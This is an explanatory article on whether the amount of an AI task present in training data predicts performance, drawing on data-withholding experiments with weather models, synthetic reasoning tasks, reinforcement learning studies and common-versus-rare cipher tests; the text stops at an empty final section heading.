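# Forecasting AI capabilities from training-data coverage: how the argument has fared on novel tasks

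## What a coverage argument claims

A coverage argument is a forecast of how well an AI system will do a task, based on how much of its training data resembles that task. The forecaster expects the system to do well if the data contain a great deal like the task, and badly if they contain little or nothing like it. For example, people often don't write down the ordinary habits of the place they live in, and the text that AI developers collect comes mostly from Western sources, so a forecaster would expect a language model to know more about daily life in the United States than in Ethiopia. The results of *BLEnD* (2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on everyday knowledge in many cultures, matched this forecast. The models averaged 79% on short-answer questions about American culture and 12% on those about Ethiopian culture.

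The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the evidence published in February 2026, still gave those two figures, but at least one newer model shows a much smaller gap. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition that reused the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 77% on the Ethiopian questions and 95% on the American ones. The two pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because the older ones are averages over many models and cover only short answers, but the Ethiopian score is lower in both. Two competition entries scored above 96% on the Ethiopian questions, so the missing knowledge was obtainable.

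*Training-data coverage* is the extent to which a system's training data contain the facts, skills or combinations of these that a task needs. In a *coverage argument*, a forecaster predicts that a system will do poorly on a task if coverage is thin and well if it is rich. The usual alternative is *trend extrapolation*, in which forecasters extend past growth in computing power, benchmark scores or the length of the tasks that systems can finish.

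### Never, worse or later

Coverage arguments come in three strengths, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

The boldest version is that a system will never learn a task absent from its data. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) made a claim of this kind. It accepted that language models might combine familiar ideas or explore within an existing style of thinking, but held that changing the style of thinking itself was "not achievable through the current LLM training solutions". Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, gives a more careful version that includes a mechanism. Gangloff argues that if present systems work by recombining and searching over a stock of existing moves, and someone has fixed in advance what type of object they search for, then they cannot in principle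 invent a new type of object, even with more time or computing power. The conclusion depends on the first condition, which Gangloff infers from the pattern of what AI systems have discovered so far and treats as an open empirical question.

A weaker claim is that, at a given date, a system will do worse on a thinly covered task than on a well-covered one. The Ethiopian questions fit this claim, as do the results of *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). The paper counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples multiplied by a fixed factor. For example, if going from 100 pictures of something to 1,000 produces a certain gain, the next equal gain requires 10,000. The pattern held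 even after the researchers removed from a 200-million-image collection the 50 million images most like the test images. The models were CLIP, which matches images to text, and early image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Newer systems have since replaced them.

The third claim is that a system will master rare tasks later than common ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this into a hypothesis about neural networks in general. On their account, a network learns knowledge and skills in separate pieces, starting with those that help most often in prediction, so it learns rarely useful pieces only when it is larger or trained on more data.

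Different observations count against each version. One clear success refutes "never", provided that the task really was absent from the data. A success two years later does not count against "worse at this date", which only a fair comparison at that date can test. Testing "later" requires comparing when models first succeeded at two tasks that differ in frequency but are otherwise similarly difficult. A failure observed today is compatible with all three claims, so it is easy to collect evidence for "worse" and then conclude "never".

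### How a system comes by its data

A language model learns in stages, and a task missing from one stage may appear in another. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model practises prediction on billions or trillions of examples of text or other data. Each error leads to a small adjustment of its *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output. When people say that something is "not in the training data", they usually mean the pretraining data.

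*Reinforcement learning* is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Developers use it heavily for *verifiable tasks*, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that must pass tests, because a computer can check the results automatically and reliably. The attempts are new data that no person wrote, so a model can have practised a task many thousands of times even if the task is missing from everything humans have published.

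With *in-context learning*, a model picks up a task from the prompt or recent interaction, such as a few worked examples or the written rules of a game, without any change to its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Brown and colleagues in 2020, who defined it as using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone. The context depends on the model's *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. If the harness allows web searches, the model can look up information about an Ethiopian holiday that isn't stored in its weights.

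*Contamination* is coverage that the tester did not intend, in which the training data contain the test questions or close variants of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such variants in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish those data. They looked for passages that set or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does this. The researchers found such a passage for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The search covered all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. The researchers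 checked only the 100 closest matches per question in each data set, and they expect a deeper check to find more duplicates for CodeForces. No single standard filter for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

It is hard to know whether a task is absent from a model's training data. Outsiders cannot search the data for most leading models, and even for Olmo 3, the developers' own filtering missed most of the near-copies. A forecaster who calls a task absent is usually guessing from how rare it seems on the open web.

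### What can be missing

Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) divides data shortages into three types. A shortage of *quantity* means the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means the data demonstrate the right skill at too low a level, as when a collection of mathematics solutions lacks careful step-by-step work by experts. A shortage of *coverage* means the knowledge or skill does not appear at all. Forethought's examples are how to operate the machines in a factory, and how to build a financial model in Excel when the data contain only finished models. The Excel case shows that a subject can appear often in the data while the skill is missing, because people publish the finished product without recording how they made it.

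Collecting more of the same kind of data makes up for a shortage of quantity, but it doesn't fill gaps in coverage. Forethought connects these gaps to what it sees as a general weakness of current systems: they need far more data than a person does to learn something new, and what they learn carries over less well. A model learns what a Transformer is (the network design behind most language models) from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, rather than from the paper that introduced it. Forethought's essay still concludes that data gaps delay progress but don't end it, partly because companies can fill them. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations.

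A coverage gap can be a missing fact, skill or combination. A missing *fact*, such as what people in a certain region eat at a wedding, is often arbitrary, so a system can't work it out by reasoning and has to be given it or look it up. A system may acquire a missing *skill* by practice if a computer can score its attempts. In a missing *combination*, every part appears somewhere in the data and only their joint use is new. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to solve such combinations after learning each part separately. There are so many more combinations than parts that no data set holds more than a small share of them, so a forecaster who counts every unseen combination as a gap will predict failure almost everywhere.

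### New in what respect

A *novel task* is one for which the training data contained neither the solution nor anything close to it. "Close" can mean several things, and a forecast can be checked only if it specifies which meaning it uses.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on three kinds of *out of distribution* mathematics problem, meaning problems that differ systematically from the training examples. Each kind has matched sets of training and test problems. The first kind is a new instance of a familiar problem, such as counting the rectangles inside a regular dodecagon after training on octagons. The second is a new combination of skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after training on the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials. The third needs a new approach. For example, the model trains on counting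 possible words by listing cases, and is tested on a version where it makes more sense to count too many and subtract the excess. After the researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen family (trained them further on the narrow problem sets), the models improved notably on new instances, only a little on new combinations and hardly at all on new approaches. The claim that a model "fails out of distribution" can therefore be true for one kind of new problem and false for another. These results are from mid-2025, for particular models with narrow training, and don't set a limit on later systems.

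A task can also be new because its *rules* are new, as in an invented board game. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, although the same learning algorithm can master both games. A task that is unfamiliar to a trained network may therefore still be learnable with the same training method.

A new *idea* requires more than coping with somebody else's rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) uses Margaret Boden's work on creativity to distinguish exploration within a field's existing rules, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, from changes to the rules, such as relativity and non-Euclidean geometry. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The subtraction trick in *OMEGA* is a standard technique, so it was new at most to the fine-tuned model.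 Galois's use of groups to determine which equations can be solved in radicals, one of Gangloff's examples, was new to everyone. A system could find the subtraction trick unaided and still never produce anything like group theory.

### A learner that only memorises

How coverage turns into performance is easiest to see in a toy model from Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*. Imagine an endless list of items, numbered from the most common to the rarest, each with one correct answer. Item *i* turns up with probability p(i). The learner stores every item it meets together with the answer. Later it repeats the stored answer if it has met the item before, and fails if it has not. Its error after *n* examples is therefore the chance that the next item is one it has never met:

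error(n) = Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i))^n

The factor (1 − p(i))^n is the chance that item *i* was absent from all *n* examples, and p(i) is the chance that it appears in the next one.

Now let the frequencies follow a Zipf law, as word frequencies in ordinary text roughly do, so that p(i) is proportional to i^−(1+a) for some positive number *a*. A small *a* means that rare items together make up a large share of the total. After *n* examples the learner has probably met the items whose probability is well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. The border lies near item number n^(1/(1+a)). The combined probability of everything beyond position *k* shrinks in proportion to k^−a, and putting the border in place of *k* gives the result:

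error(n) ∝ n^−(a/(1+a))

With a = 1, the exponent is one half, and Hutter calculates the error more exactly as about 0.886/√n. That is roughly 9% after a hundred examples and 0.9% after ten thousand, so each hundredfold increase in data cuts the error tenfold. With a = 0.1, the exponent is only 1/11, and cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred billion times more data.

Suppose one rare item in this world has a probability of one in a million. After 100,000 examples, there is a 90% chance that the learner has still not met it. After a million examples the chance is 37%, and after five million it is below 1%. With any given amount of data, the learner does worse on this item than on a common one, but it will probably master the item later. It will fail forever only on items whose probability is exactly zero. Such items can occur in practice, because the formula applies only if new data keep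 coming from the whole list, and real data may leave some items out. For example, a hundred times more web text may still contain no recording of anyone operating a particular machine.

The learner can handle only what its training data covers, yet its overall error falls along a smooth curve that is easy to extrapolate. Researchers observe curves of this general shape, called *scaling laws*, when they train real models with more data, more computing power or larger networks. Coverage arguments and trend extrapolation can therefore be compatible. In Hutter's setting, the trend predicts how much error remains, and coverage predicts which items the learner will get wrong. The overall curve is of little help in predicting performance on a particular rare task.

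Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern for skills as for stored items. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a Zipf law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average error declined smoothly. Their theory also gives the exponent a/(1+a) for the decline in error as data grows. Their evidence from real language models is more tentative, because performance on most individual predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one.

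A smooth curve does not show that coverage caused it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The data had no Zipf-like pattern, but the curves still followed power laws. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied artificial languages with nested grammars. When the task was to predict the next word, as in pretraining, the nesting set the long-run rate of improvement, and the frequencies of the grammar's rules affected only the details.

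### Transfer, which the model leaves out

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he thinks it captures at least one true reason for the curves. In the model, learning about one item never helps with another. Michaud and colleagues mention the sum 2534 + 7261. A learner that only memorises would have to see all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers to answer every such sum. A system that has learned to add and carry can do them all, including the great majority that nobody has ever printed. The same training data can therefore have terrible coverage of individual sums but excellent coverage of the methods needed to solve them.

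Hutter sketches a repair that groups similar items into cells and assumes that a learner that has seen one item in a cell will get the others right. The same mathematics then applies to cells. He notes that no one can define the cells in advance, because which items a learner treats as similar probably depends on how much it has already seen. Much of the disagreement over coverage arguments is about how wide these cells are. Sceptics think they are narrow, so that a small change to a problem puts it outside anything the system knows.

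Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. It stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. The comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective anyway and is a small model, with seven billion parameters. Taken at face value, the range of tasks that improved was about as wide as one benchmark, which is far wider than memorisation would produce and much narrower than reasoning in general.

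### Four questions for each case

To find out how a coverage argument fared, one has to ask:

1. Who predicted what, and when? A "never" from 2022 and a "worse for now" from 2022 can meet the same later success and deserve opposite verdicts.
2. Which data did the forecaster take to be missing: facts, skills or combinations?
3. What happened, and in what respect was the task still new when the system attempted it?
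4. Did the system generalise, or did somebody supply the missing data? The supply may come as fresh text, paid demonstrations, practice under reinforcement learning, or material that the harness puts in front of the model.

The last question is usually the hardest, because the answer often depends on training data that the developer has not published. It also affects the verdict most. If a system succeeds only after its developer buys ten thousand demonstrations, a forecast that it would never succeed was wrong, but the forecaster correctly identified what the system lacked.

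## Experiments that withhold data on purpose

When a commercial model fails at a rare task, outsiders usually can't tell whether the failure comes from a gap in its training data or from the difficulty of the task. Some researchers therefore train their own models. They remove chosen material from the data, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the complete set.

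### A weather model without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed tropical cyclones stronger than Category 2 from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, to test whether it could still forecast a Category 5 cyclone, the strongest class. FourCastNet predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and feeding each prediction back in gives a forecast several days long. The researchers trained it on the years 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

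The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Categories 3 to 5, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. The researchers used the 988 hPa threshold to prepare their training sets.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
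| Random removal | A random 25% of the samples, none of them with strong tropical storms | About as good as with full data |
| No strong storms | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% of the total | Far too weak |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Much better for Pacific storms than with no strong storms at all |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Much better for Atlantic storms than with no strong storms at all |

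The random removal is the control. Without it, a critic could blame the failure on the smaller amount of data.

The researchers trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. When the training data was complete or had been cut at random, nearly all the forecasts took Lee's pressure below 970 hPa, about a day late. When the training data had no strong storms, every forecast began with Lee weakening, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The researchers also started some forecasts when a storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced data, and the model's forecasts then weakened the storm towards the strengths in that data.

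Standard scores did not show this. The version trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones. This is a real example of what Hutter's toy model implies, that average error is weak evidence of how a model will do on a particular rare item.

The single-basin versions show that learning partly carried over between oceans. The version trained without strong Pacific storms still forecast that all 13 Pacific test storms would intensify, and it forecast 3 of them about as well as the version trained on the full data. It had learned about strong cyclones in other oceans and applied this in the Pacific, even though its inputs implicitly reveal location. Every training set also contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but these did not help with forecasting strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside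 the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from heat released by condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. In Hutter's terms, strong tropical cyclones in different oceans at least partly shared a cell, which did not include weak tropical cyclones or strong storms from higher latitudes.

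Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of weather. They expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness, because those models learn in much the same way.

### How later weather models fared

Rainfall in Dubai in April 2024 appeared to be a counterexample. The area received 60 mm in 12 hours. Two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the maximum for that region in their training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), some of the cyclone researchers and new collaborators argue that the models learned from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which were in the training data and had as much rain or more, rather than extrapolating from Dubai's own weaker storms. They call this "translocation".

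To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rain forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because capping the rain replaces real examples with false ones in which a powerful storm brings moderate rain. The model may simply have learned that false rule.

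The same work found a failure that coverage can't fully explain. GraphCast's training data included storms of this type with up to 126 mm, but it forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five later storms that brought about 90 mm or more. The researchers attributed part of the shortfall to blurring. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and a model can lower its average error by smoothing out sharp peaks.

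Blurring also matters in a dispute over record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared leading AI models with the main physics-based model of the European weather centre, ECMWF. Most of the AI models were better on weather in general, but they were worse on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, and they fell further short the more a record was broken. Each of these models gave a single forecast. The researchers predicted that newer AI models, which give a range of possible outcomes, would "likely face similar extrapolation challenges".

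Within six months, new results largely contradicted that prediction. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four of the newer models on records set in 2022. For heat and cold, the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) at almost every forecast length and margin by which the old record was broken. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin grew. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same result for heat.

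Van Velthoven and colleagues also explain why the earlier test was harsh. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees. A model that minimises squared error will forecast 40. If evaluators look only at the days that reached 42, the forecast is always two degrees too low, however well the model has learned how heat works.

Neither result overturns the cyclone experiment, because both studies define a record for one location and one calendar month. Record heat in one place may be ordinary in another, so a model could forecast it from what it learned about other places.

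In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the AI model FGN located tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025. However, FGN tended to underestimate peak winds. Training-data coverage helps explain the difference, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are common, while the extreme winds near its centre are rare.

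Peak winds are hard to forecast partly because global weather data are too coarse to show them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which trains on such data together with a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database is about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, the model forecast intensity better than a specialised American hurricane model. So a small amount of the right data helped a lot, although all the test storms may have closely resembled storms in the database.

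The best evidence for extrapolation comes from a different kind of system, StormGen, which Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built to continue a storm from its first hours of rain over southeast Texas. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, they removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak.

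StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's, though. The researchers told it to produce an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. Only a third of StormGen's continuations came close, which is acceptable for a planner who wants a range of scenarios to test flood defences but would be poor for a forecaster.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

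With language models, researchers can go further and create a small artificial training set, so they know every example in it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their problems use short strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to apply two operations in a row and write down each result.

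When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got 100% of the solutions exactly right. Exact matches fell to 0.01% when the models were trained on the alphabet shift done twice and on the shift and rotation in both orders, then tested on the rotation done twice. When the test involved an operation missing from training, exact matches fell to 0%.

Exact matching counts an output with even one wrong letter as a failure. On a measure of how much editing the output needed, where 0 is perfect, the models scored 0.13 on the new combination and 0.30 on pairs built entirely from an unseen operation. The output needed more editing when the test was further from the training data.

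One result suggests the models were matching patterns. The researchers trained some models on only one order of the mixed pair of operations, then tested them on the reverse order. The models' final answers were all correct, but their written steps were all wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could follow the order it had learned and still produce the right string.

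The researchers also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol in the question also lowered performance, especially when the change affected the letters or the names of the operations.

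The models quickly learned a transformation missing from their training data when examples of it were added at a rate of about 1.5 per 10,000. This fits the argument that poor coverage makes models worse at a task for now, and counts against the argument that they will never learn it, at least where someone can supply the examples.

Zhao and colleagues back up their account with a theorem. If B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), then with high probability

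test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

The theorem gives an upper bound on error but doesn't predict that error will reach it. In the disputed cases, where the test contains only unseen combinations, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Error can never exceed B, so the theorem is consistent with any possible error in these cases. For example, a system that has learned to add and carry can make no mistakes on sums that are all new to it, even though Δ is 1. Evidence of failure therefore has to come from the experiments.

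The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and saw similar trends. This partly answers the objection that results from small models may not hold for large ones, although leading commercial models are much larger.

A second objection remains, about the breadth of training. Training on only three pairings of two operations gives a model little evidence that operations can be combined freely, since a separate recipe for each pairing fits the data just as well. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of only 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Those models could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations when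 given many attempts. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than model size, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Word-frequency effects in deployed models suggest that variety doesn't remove the problem entirely.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Zhao and colleagues gave the model worked examples of the missing skill. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only problems and a score, so it has to find the solutions itself. If it can find solutions that pretraining did not prepare it for, a gap in the pretraining data matters much less.

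Researchers usually study this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100), but if its success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. Training is also affected, because when every attempt fails, the scores don't distinguish between them and there is nothing to reinforce.

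Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested base models and the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

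A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable without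 adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's output, did add new abilities.

Their conclusion was about the methods of early 2025. They suggested that larger-scale training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction might give a different result, so they were not among those who said "never".

Other researchers soon reported the opposite. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams led by Liu, Yuan and others found substantial gains from reinforcement learning in 2025 on synthetic tasks that pretraining had barely covered. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the two sides were testing problems at different distances from the pretraining data. To check, they pretrained models on data they had designed themselves.

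Their problems are stories about things like animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, each requiring a known number of arithmetic operations. A solution counts only if every step is right. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the models went through reinforcement learning on one of several ranges of difficulty. On the kinds of problems that pretraining had covered, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model only occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on ones with 15 to 20, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training worked best at what the researchers call the "edge of competence", where problems are hard but the model sometimes succeeds.

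The idea of an edge suggests how a model could move well beyond its starting point in stages. Suppose a problem has two steps, and the model gets each right independently 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.01% of attempts, so 128 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success. If the model practises only the first step until it succeeds 90% of the time, the success rate for the whole problem rises to 0.9%, and the chance over 128 attempts rises to 69%. Zhang and colleagues recommend updating the set of practice problems as the model improves, for much the same reason. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, using a curriculum, or planned order of training problems.

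A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues withheld a kind of story instead of a level of difficulty. Pretraining covered one kind thoroughly, in problems with up to 20 operations. The other kind appeared only in the simplest problems, and the researchers varied how often. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every level of difficulty. The skills did not transfer to the second kind when it had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% they did, even for problems with 20 operations. The arithmetic was the same in both kinds, so the models lacked basic familiarity with the second kind of story, and extensive practice during reinforcement learning did not make up for it.

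Developers can provide that foothold before reinforcement learning begins, for example through *mid-training*. In this stage, which follows pretraining, the model continues to learn by prediction, but on narrower, more relevant examples. With the same total computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Companies that buy training environments, where a model can practise a task and receive a score, face the same constraint, since a model learns little from an environment until it succeeds there at least occasionally.

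The 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to commercial models. It comes from one model size and a pretraining set of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 1% is 100 million. In a set a thousand times larger, the same 100 million tokens would make up 0.001%. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and a forecaster would need to know that before concluding that a model can't do a rare task.

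## Text tasks that are rare in the training data

Researchers outside an AI company can't withhold training data from its models, but they can give a model two versions of the same task, one common on the web and one rare. If both versions need the same steps, a gap in accuracy probably comes from the training data.

Razeghi and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appeared in the pretraining data of some openly available models, and found that the models did arithmetic better with common numbers than with rare ones. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. Anyone who has learned long multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24, and Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took the result as a sign of memorisation. The problem soon disappeared on the easiest sums.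 In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got all 1,000 two-digit additions right.

### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues noted that language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of Internet text. They predicted that, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant, models would do better when the task is common online and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. A likely input would also help, but less. They stressed that they meant "harder" and not "impossible", so this was a claim of the "worse at this date" kind.

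Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, CAT becomes PNG. To decode it, count back 13 places from each letter:

- P is letter 16, and 16 − 13 = 3, which is C.
- N is letter 14, and 14 − 13 = 1, which is A.
- G is letter 7, and 7 − 13 = −6. Counting back past A continues from Z, so add 26 to get 20, which is T.

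With a shift of 2, CAT becomes ECV, and the same method decodes it by subtracting 2 from each letter's position in the alphabet (5 − 2 = 3, 3 − 2 = 1 and 22 − 2 = 20). If anything, this is easier than decoding a 13-letter shift. But the 13-letter shift is about 60 times more common online, because people on web forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary news sentences under each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The prompt named the shift and included one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, the usual textbook illustration, 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 51% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. The older GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and 0% with every other shift. Difficulty can't explain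 why GPT-4 handled shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched, so frequency doesn't explain everything either. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of documents. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while the 13-letter shift appears mostly in forum posts.

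GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent sentences. Given a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. The best guess at a coded message is the sentence that maximises

P(message | sentence) × P(sentence)

On this account, a model decoding a message scores each possible sentence by multiplying how well it fits the code by how likely it is in ordinary text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so likelihood makes no difference. With an imperfect decoder, likelihood can decide the answer. Suppose the right sentence has a fit of 0.6 and a wrong one has a fit of 0.1, but the wrong one is 100 times more likely in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then wins by 10 to 0.6. As this account predicts, GPT-4's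 accuracy at decoding the 13-letter shift fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on scrambled ones.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common online than reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), which makes it less likely that reversing an order is hard in itself.

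A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they report that it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

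Scores that close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was again clearly better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. On ciphers, it decoded likely sentences equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but it decoded less likely sentences better with 13. Its overall cipher accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same. On the other three tasks, the length of its reasoning was almost the same for both versions.

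It is unclear whether o1 generalised or had practised on rare ciphers during reinforcement learning, since decoding them is a verifiable task.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

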